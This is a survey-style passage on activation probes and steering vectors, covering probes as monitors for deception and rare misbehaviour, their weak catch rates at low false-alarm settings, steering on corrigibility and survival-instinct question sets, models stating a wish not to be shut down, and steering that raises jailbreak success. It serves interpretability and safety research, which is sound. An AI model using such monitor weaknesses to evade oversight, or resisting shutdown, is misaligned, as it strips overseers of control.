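An attention probe has to learn how to weight tokens as well as what to detect in them, so it should be harder to train on scarce data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes with one to ten positive examples and plenty of negative ones, as a monitor for rare misbehaviour might have. They used spam emails in Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, with 340.

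Using all the negatives worked better than discarding most of them to balance the classes. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives. On text messages, a kind of spam the probes had not seen in training, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about three percentage points.

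Attention probes had lower AUROCs than the leading probes when trained on these unequal classes. They often caught a large share of the spam when trained on balanced data, so Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that they do worse here because negatives far outnumber positives. A linear probe is the better starting point for someone with five examples of a dangerous behaviour and thousands of ordinary transcripts.

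Bakker and Louizos ran into a similar problem when they tried to move probes from one language model to another. They described each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, so that models of different sizes would share the same coordinates. On these features, attention pooling was consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling. Giving the rarer class more weight closed part of the gap. But on ordinary activations from the same models, attention did about as well as mean pooling. Bakker and Louizos don't yet know why the type of input made a difference.

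AUROC doesn't measure whether a probe's probabilities are accurate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to estimate whether a model's forecast of a news event would turn out correct. In their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. A covariance probe, which records how pairs of directions vary together across the text, ranked them equally well and gave much more accurate probabilities. Its average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the confidence the model expressed in words. An overconfident probe is acceptable for choosing the most suspicious cases to send to a human reviewer, but not when its output is read as a probability.

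### The best direction for detecting and for steering

Researchers often fit one direction and use it both to detect a concept and to steer with it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same direction suits both. They moved gradually from one kind of linear probe to another with the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where Σ describes how activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects fully for that variation, as linear discriminant analysis does. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction becomes the plain difference in means.

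For detection, the best value of λ was close to the average variance per coordinate. It gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For steering, the best directions were much closer to the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. At these strengths, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the model's preference for them only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, but directions between the two steered better than either. Some of that advantage disappeared when the same texts were used for both detection and steering.

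Bajwa and Poesio found the same division for deception and high-stakes conversations, where logistic regression was better for detection and difference in means was better for steering. They measured steering mainly by how it changed the model's judgments of a transcript, and it changed the model's own written answers much less. For sycophancy, difference in means was best for detection, while the attention probe's direction was best for steering. However, they never steered with the last-token direction that had detected sycophancy best, so this exception may come from how token activations were pooled.

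The penalty λ in logistic regression works in a similar way, and a very strong penalty turns the fitted direction towards the difference in means. Reports of "logistic regression" often mention the choice of penalty only in the technical details. Bajwa and Poesio set λ to 10 because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had used that value for deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, but Bajwa and Poesio applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and to two further behaviours. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a better reason for using one fixed penalty for their main results, since someone with three positive examples can't spare any for tuning.

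### The layer a probe reads

Probing studies disagree a good deal about layers, even when they use the same model.

| Study | Model (number of layers) | Layer | Relative depth | How the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B (80) | 31 | 0.39 | Sweep with an early probe design |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Llama-3.3-70B (80) | 50 | 0.63 | No sweep |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B (42) | 20 | 0.48 | Taken from Kantamneni and colleagues |
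| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 12, 19 or 20 | 0.38–0.63 | Sweep for each behaviour |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Eternis-Forecaster 8B (36) | 21 | 0.58 | Sweep over layers, pooling rules and positions |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama and Qwen (32), Gemma (48) | 14 or 21 | 0.44 | Fixed in advance, then checked |

The public SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Llama reads its activations at layer 50, which probably explains the choice of that layer. McKenzie and colleagues kept layer 31, which they say they had picked from an earlier sweep, even though the sweep in their paper peaks at layer 30. This almost certainly did no harm, because accuracy declined only slowly after the peak.

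The most useful evidence on how much the layer matters comes from Sadeghi and Becker, who repeated their measurements at ten depths for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a factual question. In all nine combinations of model and concept, the layer they had fixed in advance came within 0.006 AUROC of the best one. This means the best layer would correctly rank at most six more of every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative examples.

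Any layer from three-eighths of the way through the model onwards would have worked about as well as theirs, since the AUROC for any one model and concept varied by no more than 0.04 across those layers. Only early layers were clearly worse, with scores between 0.65 and 0.92 an eighth of the way through. Bajwa and Poesio's sweep for deception was also nearly flat, at 0.996 or higher from layer 11 to layer 20. A layer somewhere in the middle is therefore a fairly safe default for probing.

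That conclusion doesn't carry over to steering. In the same sweep, moving from layer 21 to layer 27 in Gemma lowered the AUROC for truthfulness only from 0.968 to 0.964, but cut the effect of difference-in-means steering by more than 90%.

A small difference in AUROC can hide a larger one at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%.

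These sweeps also test probes on the same kind of text they were trained on. When Bajwa and Poesio moved their high-stakes probes from synthetic prompts to real conversations, every AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, a much larger drop than any reasonable change of layer caused in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved their probes. For a monitor that already uses a middle layer, labelling a few dozen real conversations is likely to help more than another layer sweep.

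## Prompts for testing steering and for labelling features

Studies of steering often take their test questions from a collection that Anthropic released in 2022 for a different purpose. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) built it for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, to study how a model's behaviour changes as it gets larger and as developers train it on human preferences. Writing tests by hand is slow, so they had language models write most of them and produced 154 datasets.

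In 133 of these, a model wrote statements that a person with some trait or belief would agree with, and others that the person would reject. A second model checked the labels, and the researchers kept the statements it was most confident about, up to 500 of each kind. Each statement became a yes/no question. One question in the test for openness is whether the model would say "I dislike reading fictional stories."

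Crowdworkers judged 95.5% of the labels correct, but the filter tended to keep stereotypical examples, and some datasets test something other than what their name suggests. For example, a dataset meant to test whether a model shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs includes "I support slavery" as a statement he would reject, though almost anyone would reject it.

Perez and colleagues also warn that the answers are only stated desires, and don't imply that a model has them. Hubinger, who worked on the paper, described the results as "concrete evidence" of models expressing, among other things, a preference not to be shut down. Safety researchers are interested in behaviours like this, which helps to explain why people who work on steering adopted the questions.

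### Taking a vector from an answer letter

Panickssery and colleagues took most of their seven behaviours from the human-written part of the collection. According to Anthropic's guide to the files, *Model-Written Evaluation Datasets* (2022), these questions were included "for reference and comparison". Each already had two answer options. In one question, the developers tell the model they would like it to use more slang and ask for its consent. Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change", and option B refuses.

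Panickssery and colleagues built each steering vector from the activations at the answer letter. For this item, the difference between the activations for A and B includes whatever the model represents about consenting and whatever distinguishes the letter A from the letter B.

It makes sense to read the activation at the answer letter, because the letter seems to commit the model to an option. When Panickssery and colleagues made Llama 2 start its answer with a given letter, it usually went on to justify that option.

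The usual score is the probability of an answer letter, or the difference between the logits of the two letters. Suppose a vector adds 0.2 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour, and also adds 1 in favour of A on every question. Steering then raises the score by 1.2 when A is the answer that shows the behaviour, and lowers it by 0.8 when B is. If each letter is that answer in half the questions, the measured average gain is 0.2, although the vector lowers the score on half of them. If A were that answer in 80% of questions, the measured average gain would be 0.8.

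In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues balanced the letters when they built their vectors. This should remove a general preference for A, but they found that the problem remained.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them from the Perez collection, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They turned the yes/no statements into A/B questions by offering "Yes" and "No" as the two options, in random order. For each question they measured steerability, the same slope that Gadgil and colleagues later used to choose a layer for each prompt.

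The effect varied widely between questions, which the averages did not show. Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, where adding the vector made the model less likely to choose the intended answer. In several datasets, this happened for almost half the questions.

Part of the spread came from the format. Models were often easier to steer when the intended answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The answer's letter also mattered, but the direction varied: steering towards B was easier on one corrigibility dataset, and steering towards A was easier on a dataset about self-awareness. The letter changed the effect of steering itself, unlike models' familiar preference for one letter, which a researcher can measure without steering and subtract. In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained a large share of the variation between questions, but in others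 most of it remained unexplained.

To check whether the worst datasets had been steered at the wrong layer, Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on them. The best layer was almost always the one they had already used. The same datasets also tended to steer well in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The choice of datasets can therefore make steering look effective or ineffective in a paper that tests only a few behaviours, and adding a second model may not reveal this.

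The results on changed prompts were more encouraging. Tan and colleagues extracted steering vectors under an ordinary system prompt and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. If a dataset's vector steered well under the ordinary prompt, it generally did so under the changed prompts too, with a correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, which is a drawback when the aim is to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

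Researchers may be able to spot a poor dataset before steering with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how closely the direction of each example pair's activation difference matches that of the average difference. Steering tended to work better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated. Both checks use activations the researcher already collected to build the vector.

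### From letters to free text

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people ultimately care about what a model writes. They kept multiple choice because it gives an objective score and earlier work had found that it generally agrees with open-ended tests. In one of those earlier papers, Panickssery and colleagues made A/B questions open-ended by deleting the options, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 0 to 10. They report both scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the two can be compared directly. The A/B score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

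| Behaviour | A/B: vector subtracted | A/B: no steering | A/B: vector added | Free text: vector subtracted | Free text: no steering | Free text: vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopia | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
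| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

For corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct, the two tests agree on the direction of every change. For refusal, steering raised the A/B score from 0.42 to 0.89 but left the free text unchanged. The A/B test can also miss an effect. Adding the myopia vector slightly lowered the A/B score but more than doubled the rating of the free text, and the results for sycophancy were similar. These results cover one steering strength and 50 questions per behaviour, so the smaller differences could be noise. Hundia and colleagues later found that a signal of which examples had responded to steering was much less reliable on open-ended answers, which also suggests that the two formats can give different results.

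The names of the behaviours can also mislead. Under the scoring instructions for "survival instinct", GPT-4 gives a 10 to an answer that expresses comfort with being switched off. A higher score therefore means a weaker survival instinct, the opposite of what the name suggests.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that an evaluation should use open-ended contexts, account for the model's confidence, allow comparison between behaviours, and include a baseline. Their example for the first point is a request to change the model's programming so that it speaks more formally. With the corrigibility vector, Llama 2 authorised the change when it had two options to choose from, but without options it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

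Panickssery and colleagues also apply the corrigibility vector to the same open question, and in the answer they print, the model authorises the change. Both papers describe using layer 13 and a strength of 2 on the same model. A difference in sampling or implementation could explain why the answers disagree, but either way a single printed answer is poor evidence about a steering vector.

The model's confidence matters for a similar reason. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about when it would like a new car. It chose "latter", the patient option, so the steering appeared to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have produced "immediate".

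To measure such shifts, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open prompts, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. They calculated how much steering changed the likelihood of each. A good vector makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The table gives average changes on a normalised log scale, for the quarter of the examples where the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the behaviour.

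| Intervention | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, through selected attention heads | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hallucination vector, subtracted | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Corrigibility vector | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Myopia vector | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy vector | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The myopia vector made both kinds of text less likely. A score based only on the difference between the two likelihoods would count this as a success. Pres and colleagues conclude that Panickssery and colleagues' method works less well than reported. Their own test is limited, though, because it doesn't have Llama 2 generate any text. It only measures the likelihood Llama 2 assigns to GPT-4's sentences, which may be unlike anything Llama 2 would generate.

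### The same questions in 2026

The criticism has changed how some researchers use the Perez datasets, but many still use them. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied whether steering makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. Citing Tan and colleagues, they kept only the three most steerable behaviours: corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They also scored free text instead of answer letters because it is closer to how people use models.

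Steering weakened safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average success rate of the attacks from 24.5% to 35.0%. Testing for side effects requires vectors that have their intended effect, so it is sensible to choose behaviours that steer well. But with behaviours chosen this way, the success of steering isn't fresh evidence that steering is reliable.

Le and Le (2026) kept the older format in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. They used six of the persona datasets and the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", then searched for small rewordings that would make steering fail. For conscientiousness in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, rewording lowered the average probability of the intended answer under difference-in-means steering from 0.77 to 0.26.

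That drop is limited evidence about steering, because the probability on the original questions was already 0.73 without steering, so the vector was adding little. The search also accepts any wording that lowers the answer's probability, including one that would change the unsteered answer. Le and Le's other measure tests the claim better. It is the share of cases in which the vector still pushed in the intended direction on the new wording, and it fell by up to 64%. Ordinary users' rewordings would presumably do less damage, since a program selected these ones for causing failure.

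The old questions remain attractive because they come with labels, and a researcher can score each one by comparing two numbers. They are reasonable for a first check or for extending earlier results, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* did when it used the refusal questions on a larger model. To show useful control of a model, a study needs free text and something to compare steering with.

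### Steering against plain prompting

The most obvious alternative to steering a model is to tell it what to do. Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with system prompts, using A/B questions on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For corrigibility, the average probability of the intended answer was 0.57 with neither method, 0.79 with a system prompt, 0.83 with steering and 0.93 with both. Steering alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours.

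A test with free text gave a very different picture. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked steered models to follow everyday instructions while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model then judged each answer on three questions: how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. Each gets 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean,

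$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

where c, i and f are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing, and neither does one that repeats "bridge" forever.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and Wu and colleagues placed it before the instruction. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, used half the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported the score on the other half. They also tested how well most methods could detect a concept in a text. The table shows averages over the four layers.

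| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

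Prompting scored nearly four times as high as difference in means. The low averages are probably due more to many answers scoring zero than to many mediocre answers. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero, an average of 0.239 would mean that about one answer in six succeeded. As in earlier research on probes, the linear probe in the table detects concepts almost perfectly but hardly steers at all.

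The two comparisons with prompting are compatible because they used different tasks and concepts. Moving probability between two letters is a much smaller task than writing a paragraph about a bridge that also answers an unrelated question. AxBench also mostly tests topics, which are easy to request in words, while Panickssery and colleagues steered dispositions. AxBench is therefore strong evidence against steering as a way to add a topic to a model's answers, but weaker evidence about using it to change a model's character.

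Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that comparing steering with prompting is unfair because developers trained these models to follow prompts. The objection is fair if the goal is to learn what steering reveals about a model's internals. But someone who only wants to control the output is still right to choose the method that is easier and works better.

They have a stronger objection to the SAE result. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels that Neuronpedia displays for the Gemma Scope SAEs. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will fail even if the feature works well. Wu and colleagues concede that the poor SAE scores are "at least partially" due to the automatic labels. The prompts that produce those labels therefore affected the results of the steering tests.

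### Labels from a feature's strongest examples

The standard way to label a feature automatically comes from OpenAI. Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which are the individual numbers inside its MLPs. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the excerpts on which the neuron is most active. Each token comes with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the pattern.
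2. A model that sees only the explanation reads other excerpts and guesses the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations.

If an excerpt has ten tokens and the neuron is active, at equal strength, on two of them, guesses that pick out exactly those two score 1. If the guesses also include one wrong token, the score falls to 0.76. Because the score is a correlation, guesses that are all half the true size still score 1.

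Bills and colleagues ran this on all 307,200 neurons in the model's MLPs. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Researchers then applied the procedure to SAE features, which seemed better suited to it because each one is supposed to correspond to one recognisable thing. Neuronpedia still marks many of its labels "oai_token-act-pair", after OpenAI's format of tokens paired with activations.

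Showing only the strongest examples is the part of the prompt most open to question. It keeps the prompt short, and the strongest examples usually have the clearest pattern. But a feature might have a strength of 10 on baseball scores and 3 on every other number. Even if baseball scores make up only 1% of its activations, they will fill the list of top examples. The label will be "baseball scores", and a test on more top examples will confirm it, although 99% of the feature's activations are on other numbers.

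Before anyone automated the labels, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to stand for something different. As Jørgensen and Hansen note, one possible explanation is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. But a feature's top examples still come only from the texts that someone searched, so a label made from web pages may not describe what the feature does in code or medical notes.

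### Cheaper scores and a random baseline

Simulation requires a guess for every token, which takes a lot of compute with millions of features. Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically interpreting millions of features in large language models*, proposed simpler tests. In detection scoring, a model reads the explanation and several texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens are highlighted and the model judges whether the highlighting is correct. They also wrote explanations from examples across the full range of activation strengths, which addresses the baseball problem.

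Detection requires only one answer per text, so it takes less compute, but it can be too easy. Suppose the test has ten texts about baseball that activate a feature and ten random ones that don't, one of which is about tennis. The label "sport" gets 19 of the 20 right, even if the feature responds to no sport except baseball. Harder negative examples would show that the label is too broad. Wu and colleagues included some in AxBench's detection test by writing texts that use a related word in a different sense.

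In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found a more basic limitation. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of the same models with random weights, then labelled and scored the features automatically. Features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, across several model sizes and layers.

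A random transformer still gives each token its own embedding and adds it to the residual stream, so later activations contain a good deal of information about the current token. An SAE can find a feature for the word "Paris" there, and the explanation "the word Paris" will predict its activity very well. The explanation's high score is correct because the feature does have a simple description.

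The result shows that an average explanation score can't be used to determine whether SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, because features that only recognise a token score well in both trained and random networks. This matters in practice, since Wu and colleagues report that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including a random network as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are, for instance by counting how many different tokens activate each one.

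### Labels from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the explaining prompt altogether. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and looked for SAE features whose activity matched a tag. Their score builds on F1, which combines precision (the share of posts activating the feature that have the tag) with recall (the share of tagged posts that activate it):

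$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If 50 posts are tagged "baseball", a feature that is active on all of them and on 150 posts about other sports has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. A feature that is active on 40 of them and only 10 other posts has an F1 of 0.8, so it matches the tag much better. Looking at every post, including those where the feature is inactive, avoids relying on a few striking examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also adjusted the score for how common each tag is and gave extra weight to false positives.

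Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches for each site, steered with them, and scored the results on AxBench's scale. On several sites, the scores were close to the LoRA baseline and far above those that Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. They had tuned the procedure only on layer 32, so they also tested it on layer 17 and again found a clear improvement, though prompting still did better.

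Better labels account for only part of this gain. Prompting improved too, probably because "baseball" is an easier request than many of Neuronpedia's labels. The features that the procedure selected also steered better than random ones, even with their original Neuronpedia labels. AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a way to produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen search thousands of features for the few that best match a tag. Their result shows that some SAE features are good for steering, but there may be no such feature for the particular concept someone needs.

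The judge may also have lowered the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the intended label but still received 0 for the concept, which makes the whole score 0. In their small trial, Danish students tended to rate some answers higher than the judge did but showed no clear bias for or against any steering method.

Steering can test a feature's label in a way that more examples can't. If a feature's top examples are all about baseball only because of the dataset, turning the feature up is unlikely to make the model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen regard testing labels as the main use of steering with SAEs, since steering damages the model's output too much to be of great practical value. A failed test is harder to interpret, because a label can accurately describe what activates a feature without predicting what the feature does to the output. In AxBench, choosing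 features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.
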